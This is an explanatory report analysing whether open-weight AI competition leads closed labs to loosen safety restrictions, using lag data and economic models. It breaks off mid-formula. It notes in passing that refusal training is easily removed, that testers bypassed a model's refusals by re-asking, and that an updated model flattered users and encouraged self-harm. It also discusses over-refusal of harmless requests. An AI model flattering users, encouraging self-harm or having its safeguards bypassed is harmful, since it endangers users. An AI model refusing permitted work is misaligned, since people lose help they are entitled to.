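# Whether competition from open-weight AI models leads closed labs to loosen their safety restrictions

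## The claim and the terms it depends on

Companies that build large AI models distribute them in two ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic with Claude. Others publish the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers, adjusted during training, that encode most of what the model has learned, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Most developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for sexual images of a real person or instructions for growing a pathogen. A company can enforce these restrictions when the model runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can remove the restrictions.

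Open-weight and closed models compete for many of the same customers. Some observers predict that closed labs will therefore permit more, because users they turn away can switch to an open-weight model without such restrictions. Whether the prediction holds depends a good deal on what counts as a restriction, what counts as loosening one, and what evidence would show that competition from open-weight models caused the loosening rather than something else.

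### Open-weight and closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's parameters stay private, and users reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. The distinction depends much more on who can possess the parameters than on what a licence permits. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that developers can seldom enforce licence terms once the weights are out, and cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited. The term "open-source" traditionally covers training data and code as well as weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable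 open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

A model can go from closed to open-weight after launch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During those twelve days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis correctly listed the model as proprietary, because Moonshot could still monitor its use, block customers or withdraw it.

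A closed developer keeps control of its model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the tools this allows: input and output filters, misuse monitoring, customer identity checks, patches, and recall. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

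Open-weight developers do set limits, but weaker ones. Refusal training is easy to undo, and third parties have published thousands of "uncensored" models, altered copies that seldom refuse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers only had to ask again a few times. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, at least where a developer can cut a whole scientific field. Casper and colleagues doubt that it works for hacking, because the harmful and useful skills overlap so much.

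### How far the open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. The method takes an open model's score on a general index, finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score, and counts the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed labs may have had private models at these levels even earlier.

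A lag of this kind grows by a day each day until the next open release, so the date of measurement matters. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. At the model's October launch, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it on a related index, by 58 points to 55, with three other closed flagships at 53. A few weeks later, Anthropic had a newer model. Earlier, in June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had drawn a straight line through the shrinking gap on that index, and the line reached zero on 3 December, the date of Raschka's count. Dborin reasonably distrusted the line, since the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

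Other measures are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 an average lag of four months since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is greater in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that figure in October for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

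In July, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent in a British and American assessment of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot then cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3.1 Pro still matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

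These figures don't fully capture what happens when a closed model refuses a customer's request, because the model is then useless to that customer for the task, however high its general score. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi mentions a computational biology benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 refused most of the requests, while Kimi K3 answered and beat two other closed models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. An open model can be several months behind in general ability without being behind at all on requests that a closed model refuses.

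### Four kinds of restriction

A safety restriction is any rule, refusal, filter or access condition that a developer uses to limit what its model does or for whom.

Content rules govern material that is objectionable in itself, such as sexual images and stories, political persuasion, and the faces and voices of real people. Blocks on dual-use work cover knowledge that helps both defenders and attackers, mainly in computer security and biology. A request to find a flaw in software looks the same whether the person asking plans to fix the flaw or exploit it. Developers enforce these blocks partly with classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag risky requests or answers. Some also use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

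Conditions of access determine who may use a model and which version they may use. They include age checks, proof of identity, bans for misuse, and vetted access, which means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Company-wide safety commitments are promises about the developer's own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or pausing development if the model crosses some threshold.

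Competition should affect content rules and pledges to pause development through different channels. A novelist who runs into a content rule notices immediately and can quickly try another product. Hardly any customers will ever notice a pledge to pause development, but keeping it would delay the lab's work. A lab that fears delay worries most about its fastest rival, which for now is another closed lab.

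### What counts as loosening

A lab loosens a restriction when it starts permitting requests that it still considers risky. The definition uses the lab's own judgment of risk because outsiders disagree so much about what is dangerous that any other standard would build one side's answer into the definition. A lab could get around this by declaring a category of requests harmless on the day it permits them. If the lab had learned nothing new to justify the change, the relabeling counts as loosening. Four invented cases show where the definition works and where it is hard to apply.

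Suppose a lab's classifier blocks 1,000 chemistry questions a day, of which 950 are harmless questions from students and 50 are dangerous. The lab retrains it, and it now blocks 100, including the same 50 dangerous ones. The classifier has become more accurate and the lab has not loosened its restrictions, though users will see 90% fewer refusals and say that it has. The lab would be loosening them if the new classifier let ten of the dangerous questions through and the lab knew this and released it anyway, even if the overall error rate were far lower.

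If a lab gives an unrestricted version of its model to a hospital's security staff, after checking who they are and what they want it for, it has changed the conditions of access but has not loosened its restrictions. The rule for the public stays the same, and the risk of a request depends partly on who makes it. But if anyone can pass the check by ticking a box marked "researcher", the lab has loosened the restriction for everybody, even though the rule formally remains.

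In a third case, a lab permits erotic fiction because a closed rival did so the month before. If the lab still thinks the material is risky, it has loosened its restrictions because of competition, but open-weight competition was at most an indirect cause. The rival may have been responding to an open-weight model, though that link would need separate evidence.

Suppose a lab drops a pledge to pause development if its models become too dangerous. This doesn't immediately let users do anything new, so the lab has not loosened its restrictions under the strict definition, which counts only changes in what users can do. But if the lab thinks the danger is as great as before, it has lowered its safety standard. This report therefore includes weakened commitments but records them separately from changes in what models refuse, because evidence of one is poor evidence of the other.

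### The revenue argument

The most familiar reason to expect loosening is commercial. Restrictions lose a lab customers to open-weight models, so the lab must relax them. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Many users want things that closed models refuse.
2. Open-weight models supply those things well enough.
3. The users leave for open-weight models, or could.
4. Loosening wins them back more profitably than lower prices, better quality, vetted access or letting them go.
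5. No legal, customer or reputational cost outweighs the gain.

All five must be true for the argument to work. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the whole argument has about a 33 percent chance. That figure covers only this argument, since a lab may loosen its restrictions for other reasons.

There is no longer serious doubt that open-weight models are good enough for much paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Open-weight models can also do security work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it. In economists'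 terms, customers have a better outside option, the best alternative open to them if they do not buy from a given seller. An outside option can constrain a seller before anyone has used it, which is why the premise about leaving includes "or could", and also why that premise is hard to test.

The argument that competition leads closed labs to loosen their restrictions depends mostly on the premise that loosening works better than other responses, such as cutting prices. People who make the argument tend to leave that premise unstated. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per unit of text as Claude Opus 5.5, by Willison's comparison. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A customer who switches because of those prices may never have had a request refused, and loosening restrictions would not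 bring that customer back. Closed labs have also responded by releasing open-weight models of their own. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that OpenAI and Google both offer families of such models while reserving their most capable systems for controlled services.

### The baseline argument

A lab could have a reason to loosen its restrictions even if it lost no customers. If a freely available model will answer a dangerous question, a closed model that refuses it prevents little harm but still obstructs honest users. This argument judges a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. After Kimi K3 appeared, thezvi described critics who wanted American labs to take down their classifiers on the ground that the "genie is out of the bottle". Because the argument concerns consequences rather than revenue, it would apply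 equally to a charity. A lab that accepts it has still loosened, because the lab thinks the answer is as dangerous as before and has only changed its mind about what refusing achieves.

The argument that closed labs can loosen restrictions on abilities already available in open-weight models has some merit. A user whom a closed lab refuses may take the same request to an unmonitored model, where no one can notice a pattern of misuse and stop it. But open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the argument doesn't justify loosening restrictions on abilities that only closed models have. AISI treats the months of lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to fix weaknesses that attackers will soon be able to find. Availability is also a matter of degree. Few people can run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at home, although hosting companies rent out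 access to open-weight models.

A more awkward objection is that closed labs help set the baseline they would cite. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly by distillation, meaning on the outputs of stronger models, and thezvi thinks Claude was clearly among them. One hypothesis thezvi passes on is that Kimi K3 was oddly weak at hacking because Claude refuses hacking tasks and so left little to copy. Nobody has established this. If it is right, closed labs' refusals limit what open-weight models can do, and a lab that relaxed its refusals because the help was already available would enable open-weight models to provide more of it.

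### What would show that open-weight models were the cause

When a closed lab relaxes a rule after a strong open-weight release, the timing is only the weakest kind of evidence that the release caused the change. Timing can rule the claim out if the lab announced its change before the open-weight model existed, but it can hardly establish the claim, because somebody releases a notable model every few weeks. The lab's stated reasons are better evidence, particularly in documents it did not write for publicity, but they need some discounting. A lab that was losing subscribers has reason to say instead that it wants to treat adults like adults, and a lab that wanted to relax its rules anyway may use foreign open-weight models as an excuse.

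Open-weight models may have contributed nothing to a lab's decision to loosen a restriction if a closed competitor had made the same change shortly before, or if large customers or a government had been demanding it. The most informative comparison is between restrictions on different tasks. If open-weight models are the cause, the lab should loosen restrictions on the forbidden tasks those models do well and keep restrictions on the ones they do badly. Loosening both at once suggests a cause inside the company, such as new management or a better classifier.

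An episode from January 2025 shows how these tests can quickly weaken a plausible case. DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights, along with a free app that displayed the model's reasoning step by step. According to thezvi, this forced other labs to show their models' reasoning too. The timing fits, and the labs changed the same feature that set DeepSeek apart. But this explanation comes from an observer, not the labs. Users admired the app, which a closed company could also have built. And labs that hide their models' reasoning may do so largely to stop rivals from copying it, in which case they gave up a trade secret rather than loosened a safety restriction.

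## What a seller does when a free, unrestricted product enters its market

The fourth premise of the revenue argument is that loosening restrictions wins customers back more profitably than anything else a lab could do. Companies in other industries have faced a similar choice. Software companies have competed with free software for decades, and makers of brand-name drugs face cheap copies when their patents expire.

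A seller facing a free, unrestricted rival can cut its price, improve its product, copy what people like about the rival, or make its product more different. It can also let some customers go and earn more from those who remain. Economists have modeled most of these responses, though rarely with anything like a safety restriction in mind.

### Why sellers avoid offering the same thing

If two companies sell identical products and customers buy the cheaper one, each company gains by slightly undercutting the other, until neither makes a profit. Companies usually avoid this through product differentiation, which means making their products noticeably different from their rivals'. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) analyzes when companies would choose to do this.

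The model has three stages. Companies decide whether to enter a market, then how good a product to make, and then, once they have seen each other's quality, what to charge. Price comes last because a company can change it at will, while changing the product takes longer. All customers agree about which product is better, but richer customers will pay more for higher quality. The richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, which is a narrow enough range that only two products can survive. Production costs nothing, even at the highest quality.

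With two companies in the market, one makes the best product it can and the other deliberately makes a worse one. The second company could match the first at no extra cost, but competition would then push both prices to zero. Because their products differ in quality, both companies make money, and the one with the better product makes more. When the products are fairly close, the better company's revenue is proportional to the quality gap as a share of its own product's quality. If the gap shrinks from 20 percent to 10 percent, revenue halves. The same relationship holds in this set-up when the only rival is free, because customers will pay only for the difference.

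An improving open-weight model narrows the gap in this way, and a closed lab that copied its permissiveness would remove one of the remaining differences. But permissiveness isn't quality in Shaked and Sutton's sense, because customers disagree about whether they want it. A novelist may pay more for a model that writes anything, while a school may pay more for a restricted one. A closed lab therefore has some reason to stay strict and serve customers who are poorly served by an unrestricted product. This protects the lab only partly from competition, because a hosting company can add its own filters to an open-weight model and sell that to the school.

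The two-company result is also hard to apply because at least three closed labs compete near the frontier. In Shaked and Sutton's model, when three or more companies are in the market, they all make the best possible product and none earns a profit. A wider range of customer incomes would leave room for more than two products, but Shaked and Sutton could not prove that the surviving companies would then choose different levels of quality.

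*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the AI market by dropping the assumption that everyone ranks products alike. In its setup, each platform picks one AI model to offer, users go to whichever platform serves them best, and there are no prices. In one example, half the users rate the first model 0.90 and the second 0.85, and the other half rate them 0.35 and 0.80. The first model is much worse on average, but one of the two platforms still chooses it because it is slightly better for half the users.

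Wei and colleagues prove that all platforms can settle on the same model if one group of users is large enough and clearly prefers it. A two-thirds majority is enough if minority users' ratings of the favorite and its rivals differ by no more than the favorite's lead among the majority. Closed labs whose customers mostly want the same thing could therefore all build for the majority, whether it wants a strict product or a permissive one, and leave the minority to other sellers.

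### Free software against paid software

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models the contest between Microsoft's Windows and Linux, the free operating system. New buyers arrive in every period, and each either pays for Windows or takes Linux. Both systems become more valuable as more people use them, because users report faults and outside developers write more programs. Linux gains more from each user than Windows does. But Windows starts ahead, and buyers consider only which system is the better deal today. Microsoft can't charge anyone more than the difference in value between the two.

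In a model of competition between Windows and Linux, Microsoft does best by charging less than the price that would maximize its profit today. The low price attracts users, who keep Windows more valuable than Linux, and Microsoft can charge for that advantage later. Both systems survive indefinitely, and Windows stays ahead however quickly Linux improves with use. If Microsoft instead maximized its profit one period at a time, Linux would eventually replace Windows. In this model, a company can hold off a free rival through pricing alone, although it earns less than it would as a monopolist.

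The result fails if the benefit of past sales fades too quickly. Microsoft then has to leave the market, because even giving Windows away would not keep enough users to maintain its lead. This exception may apply to AI better than the main result does. Windows users had programs and habits that tied them to it for years. A business that uses an AI model through an API can sometimes switch models with modest code changes, and a better model may appear within weeks. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat add that a fixed development cost makes exit more likely, and frontier models are expensive to develop.

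"Dynamic Mixed Duopoly: A Model Motivated by Linux vs. Windows" found that software piracy helps Microsoft compete with Linux, because people with pirated copies add to the number of Windows users. Across 45 countries in 2001, Linux servers sold less well relative to Windows servers where piracy was more common, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.09). A closed lab can deliberately get a similar benefit by offering a free version of its own model, which competes with an open-weight model on price while keeping every restriction in place.

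Operating systems also depend on the companies that write programs for them. *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006) models a paid system whose owner sets one price for users and another for application makers. The second price can be negative, meaning that the owner subsidizes the application makers. Linux is free to both groups, and nobody can adjust its prices to attract either group.

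Economides and Katsamakas found that when the owner of a paid system also makes its main application, as Microsoft does with Office, the paid system outsells and out-earns a free one unless the free system would attract more users even if everything cost nothing. This holds even when switching to the free system costs nothing. When separate companies make the paid system and its application, and the two systems are very close substitutes, the free one sells more unless switching to it is very expensive. They also found that application makers earn more on the free system and that more of them enter its market, so an open-weight model might attract developers even where it is weaker.

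For a closed lab, the nearest equivalents to these tactics are building its own applications and offering discounts or tools to companies that build on its model. Either could keep a customer who has a good open-weight alternative, without changing what the lab's model refuses. But a discount may not be enough to keep a company whose product keeps running into refusals.

*The Impact of Open Source Software on the Strategic Choices of Firms* (Jaisingh, See-To and Tam, 2008) models whether a free rival makes a company improve its product. The company first decides how much to spend on quality and then sets a price. The free product improves through outside contributions, regardless of what the company does. Customers buy less from the company when its price rises or when the free product gets better.

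A company facing a free rival charges less and spends less on quality than it otherwise would. It spends less on quality because it has fewer customers, so each improvement brings in less money. Both effects are stronger when the free product is better. But Jaisingh and colleagues found that a free product can increase spending on quality when it competes with two companies whose products are close substitutes for each other. The free product leaves them a smaller market to divide, so each spends more to defend its share. They gave the example of Quicken and Microsoft Money, two paid finance programs that competed with the free GnuCash, but could not test the prediction because data on software companies' investments are hard to get.

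The leading closed labs sell close substitutes, so they resemble the makers of Quicken and Money more than a lone company facing Linux. In this model, better open-weight systems would lead them to spend more on quality. That could include a more accurate classifier, which could keep some frustrated customers without loosening restrictions. But Jaisingh and colleagues did not model safety spending separately, and a lab could pay for new features by cutting it.

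### Openness as a competitive choice

The software models take the free product as given. AI developers also decide how open to make their own models, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes that decision together with price. In the paper, a developer sells access to its AI model to another company, which adapts it for an application. In a second period, a rival developer enters with a low fee, and the application company chooses again. The paper assumes the two AI models are equally capable, although open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months.

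Openness here means how much the developer provides to make adaptation easier, from documentation to downloadable weights. More openness leads the application company to use the model more. It also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later, because the company can reuse published tools and configurations. But experience with the first model discourages switching, because the more the company has used that model, the easier it is to adapt further. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, the company stays with the first model if *kQ* ≥ *η*, where *Q* is its first-period use, *k* is how much it learns from each unit of use, and *η* is the first developer's openness.

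The developer has three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. If experience matters little, it chooses Harvest, charging a high fee, opening the model fully and accepting that the customer will leave. If experience matters more, it chooses Defend, keeping the high fee but limiting openness so that switching stays difficult. If experience matters a great deal, it can choose Dominate, charging a low fee and opening the model more because heavy early use will hold the customer. With the values used in one of their illustrations, the openness index is 1.5 under Harvest and drops to about 0.3 at the switch to Defend. It then rises gradually to 0.4 and jumps to 1.1 at the switch to Dominate.

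Openness in this sense differs from permissiveness, since a developer can publish the weights of a model that refuses a lot or keep private one that refuses very little. The economic model still bears on the premise that competition leads labs to loosen restrictions. A customer who has spent a year fitting an application around one AI model may put up with some refusals rather than start again with a less restricted one. The seller has less of this protection if the customer can take most of that experience along. A seller may also knowingly let a customer go, as in harvest, because keeping the customer would cost more than the future business is worth.

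Xu and colleagues also find that a rule requiring full openness can lead the developer to raise its fee, because a low fee can no longer keep the customer. Price and product policy change together, so a lab that isn't loosening its restrictions may still be responding strongly to open-weight competition in some other way.

### Retreat to loyal buyers

A seller sometimes raises its price when a cheaper competitor enters the market. When a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers can sell generic versions with the same active ingredient. *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (Frank and Salkever, 1997) studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s and found that brand-name prices rose after generics entered, while generic prices fell sharply.

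Economists call this the generic competition paradox. Saha and Xu (2021), in *Generic Competition Paradox Revisited*, trace the name to a 1993 work by Scherer. They write that the usual explanation is that some buyers are loyal to the brand and not very sensitive to price, while others are ready to switch.

Suppose 40 loyal patients would pay 10 for a drug and 60 others would pay 6. Before generics arrive, the manufacturer does best by charging 6 and selling to all 100, which brings in 600. Then a generic appears at 2, and the 60 will no longer pay more than 2 for the brand. The manufacturer could match that price and earn 200. It does better by raising its price from 6 to 10 and selling only to the loyal patients, which brings in 400, a third less than before the generic arrived.

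Studies of generic entry have found that brand prices sometimes rise and sometimes fall, which would be expected if the size of the group of loyal buyers varies from drug to drug. That group can also be small. Aitken, Berndt and colleagues (2013) examined six widely prescribed drugs that lost exclusivity in the United States between 2009 and 2013. In the first six months, use shifted away from the brands faster than average prices fell, and by a much larger proportion.

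A closed lab could likewise cater to the customers who stay. If the customers who most dislike restrictions leave for open-weight models, those who remain will complain less about strictness, and some, such as banks and schools, may want more of it. The lab would then have less reason to loosen its restrictions than before those models appeared, and might even tighten them. The drug studies show that a seller can respond to cheaper competition in this way, but not how likely a lab is to do so. Doctors usually choose the drug and insurers often pay for it, so patients are less sensitive to price than a business billed for every word its software generates. The studies also don't involve any change in the product's safety.

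### When loosening pays

An example with invented numbers helps show when loosening would beat these other responses. Suppose a closed lab has 1,000 customers, closed rivals hold the price at 7 per customer, and serving a customer costs nothing. Eight hundred are ordinary users who seldom see a refusal and value the model at 10 whether the lab is strict or loose. The other 200 often run into refusals and value the model at 8 if the lab is strict and 12 if it is loose.

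Customers choose the option with the highest value minus price. Loosening restrictions also causes expected harm, which gives the lab a loss of *L*. This loss includes lawsuits, lost reputation, and harm to other people to the extent that the lab counts it.

With no open-weight model available, all 1,000 buy from the lab under either policy. The 200 get a net value of 1 from a strict lab and 5 from a loose one, but the lab cannot charge them for the difference. Its revenue is 7,000 either way, so it has no commercial reason to take on *L*.

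Now an open-weight model appears that gives ordinary users a net value of 2 and the 200 a net value of 3, after the cost and effort of running it. Ordinary users stay with the lab, where they get 3. The 200 get 1 from a strict lab and 5 from a loose one, so they stay only if the lab loosens. Loosening therefore brings in 200 × 7 = 1,400, and the lab gains 1,400 − *L*. If the open-weight model is good enough to give the 200 a net value of 6, they leave whether or not the lab loosens, and loosening again earns nothing.

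| Net value of the open-weight model to the 200 | Revenue if strict | Revenue if loose | Extra revenue from loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such model | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,600 | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 0 |

The commercial pressure to loosen is greatest when the open-weight model is good enough to draw customers away from a restricted lab but not from a loose one. In the example, this happens when the model gives the 200 customers a net value between 1 and 5. Real customers differ from one another, so the pressure would rise and fall more gradually. If the 200 customers' net values were spread evenly from 1 to 5, loosening would keep all of them and bring in 1,400. If the model improved until the values ran from 3 to 7, half the customers would leave even if the lab loosened, and loosening would bring in 700. At 5 to 9, loosening would bring in nothing.

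Further progress in open-weight models could thus increase or reduce the pressure, depending on where they stand now. If the closed lab made its model worth 2 more to everybody at the same price, the range that creates pressure would move up from 1–5 to 3–7. An open-weight model that improved at the same pace, always a few months behind, could stay in that range for a long time.

The baseline argument, by contrast, is strongest when the open-weight model is so good that the 200 customers leave whether or not the lab loosens its restrictions. In that case, the lab no longer has a commercial motive to loosen them.

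#### Other ways to keep the same customers

Suppose the open-weight model gives the 200 a net value of 3, at which loosening is profitable, and that *L* is 1,000. Loosening for everyone then earns the lab 400 more than staying strict and letting the 200 go. Cutting the price to 5 would also keep the 200 if they stay when the two options are equally good, since the strict model is worth 8 to them and would then give them a net value of 3. But the lab would earn 5,000, compared with 5,600 if it let them go, because it would collect 1,000 from the 200 and lose 1,600 on ordinary users who were not going to leave. At these prices, a general cut earns more than letting people go only if at least 286 of the 1,000 users are about to leave.

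The lab does better with vetted access. Suppose it keeps 150 of the 200 users, and the other 50 fail or decline the check. The program costs 200, which covers the checks and any harm that approved users cause, so the lab gains 150 × 7 − 200 = 850.

| Response | Revenue | Added cost | Gain over letting the 200 go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay strict and let them go | 5,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut everyone's price to 5 | 5,000 | 0 | −600 |
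| Loosen for everyone | 7,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Vetted access for 150 | 6,650 | 200 | 850 |

Loosening for everyone would beat vetted access only if *L* were below 550. If loosening would do 1,000 worth of harm but the lab expects to bear only 300 of it, loosening for everyone looks better to the lab by 250. Liability law or a public scandal could reverse that ranking without any change in the open-weight model. The ranking also depends on how well vetting works, and real programs differ in how many legitimate users they let in.

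Two other responses could also work. The lab could offer a discount only to the 200, which would bring in 1,000 without any loosening, but ordinary users would have an incentive to pretend to be among them. Or the lab could improve its classifier. The 200 may value a strict model at only 8 partly because it blocks harmless requests by mistake. If fixing this raises the value to 10, they would get a net value of 3 and stay, and the lab would gain 1,400 minus the cost of the work.

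#### What the results depend on

The first result, that loosening earns nothing until an open-weight model arrives, depends on the fixed price. If the lab had no closed rivals and could set its own price, it could earn at most 8,000 while strict, by charging everyone 8 or only the ordinary users 10. If it loosened, it could charge everyone 10 and earn 10,000. It would therefore gain 2,000 − *L* from loosening even without an open-weight model. Once the model arrived, with net values of 2 and 3, the lab could earn at most 6,400 if strict and 8,000 if loose, so the gain from loosening would fall to 1,600 − *L*. Whether open-weight competition adds to the pressure to loosen depends on how much pricing power closed labs already had.

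The example also keeps the closed rivals' restrictions fixed. If one of them loosened and kept its price at 7, the 200 customers would get a net value of 5 there and leave a strict lab. That lab would then have the same 1,400 in revenue to win back by loosening, even with no open-weight model in the market.

Another assumption is that each customer uses only one product. Many people could use a closed model for most of their work and an open-weight one only when the closed model refuses a request. If the 200 customers pay by use and move a tenth of their work to an open-weight model, the strict lab loses 140 instead of 1,400. If they pay a flat subscription and keep it, the lab loses nothing. Loosening would then be hard to justify on revenue, even though all 200 regularly use an open-weight model.

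The ordinary users matter most, because there are four times as many of them as frustrated users, and the example assumes they don't care how loose the model is. Suppose instead that they value a loose version at 9.5. They would still prefer it to the open-weight model, by 2.5 to 2, but a strict closed rival charging 7 would offer them 3, and the lab could lose all 800. Loosening would be a mistake even if far fewer left. With *L* at 1,000, loosening gains only 400, so losing 58 ordinary users, about 7 percent, would more than cancel that gain. Even if *L* were zero, losing more than 200 would cost more than the frustrated users bring in.

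A lab could try to avoid this by keeping the strict version as the default and offering a looser one that customers have to switch on. Ordinary users would then see no change in their answers. But the plan fails if users' employers or newspapers judge the lab by the worst output of either version.

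## Whether competition lowers safety standards

The last premise of the revenue argument is that no legal, customer or reputational cost outweighs what a lab gains by loosening. In the worked example, the cost *L* included harm to other people only to the extent that the lab counted it. How much the lab counts depends largely on who suffers when a safeguard fails. Competition tends to strengthen safeguards that protect the buyer and weaken those that protect other people.

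### Harm to buyers and harm to strangers

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the buyer and seller, as when a factory's smoke harms its neighbors.

Suppose a safeguard adds $3 to the cost of serving a customer and prevents $5 worth of harm. The customer might be a bank that would have to compensate borrowers if its chatbot gave them false information. The bank will pay up to $5 more for a model with the safeguard. A seller that drops the safeguard can cut its price by $3, but its product is now worth $5 less to the bank, so the bank will buy from a rival that kept it.

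If the harm would fall on a stranger instead, the customer will pay nothing to prevent it, and a seller that drops the safeguard can undercut its rivals by 3. Society as a whole is worse off by 2, but neither the customer nor the seller has a reason to care. More competition strengthens the incentive in both cases, because customers can more easily switch to the seller that suits them.

Some customers want the harmful output itself. Someone who wants a fake sexual image of a colleague will pay more for a model without the safeguard, so a seller could gain by dropping the safeguard even if it cost nothing to run. Lawsuits and scandals can shift part of the harm back to the seller, and the fifth premise fails if they shift enough of it.

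### Racing to build the first system

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a well-known warning about competition and AI safety, models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

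Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so teams choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because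 each team is half as likely to win without cutting safety and so has less to lose from the added risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the risk when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% |
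| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information adds to the danger here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes risks if the second-strongest team is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

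In the race model, only first place counts, and a team can get there sooner by taking fewer precautions. An open-weight developer that stays months behind never wins that race, but it can still take customers from a closed lab by offering something cheaper or less restricted. The lab could win some of them back by permitting more requests, but this wouldn't make its next model arrive sooner, whereas skipping safety tests might. The race model is therefore more relevant to labs' promises to test or pause than to which requests their models refuse.

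When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so an open-weight developer has no effect while it remains in third place, however quickly it improves. It can affect the leader's safety if it reaches second place. Moonshot briefly held that position on one index in October.

The race model also shows that developers can lower safety even when they take the harm into account. Each team counts a disaster as a total loss but still takes risks because it does not want to lose to a rival.

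### Safety that buyers pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, which suffer when the AI goes wrong. In Tsoy's example, the companies are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's doesn't.

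The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more training data. It then bargains with each company over the fee. Each company can add its own safety training, which benefits only that company, before deciding how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later steps when making earlier choices.

A company's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

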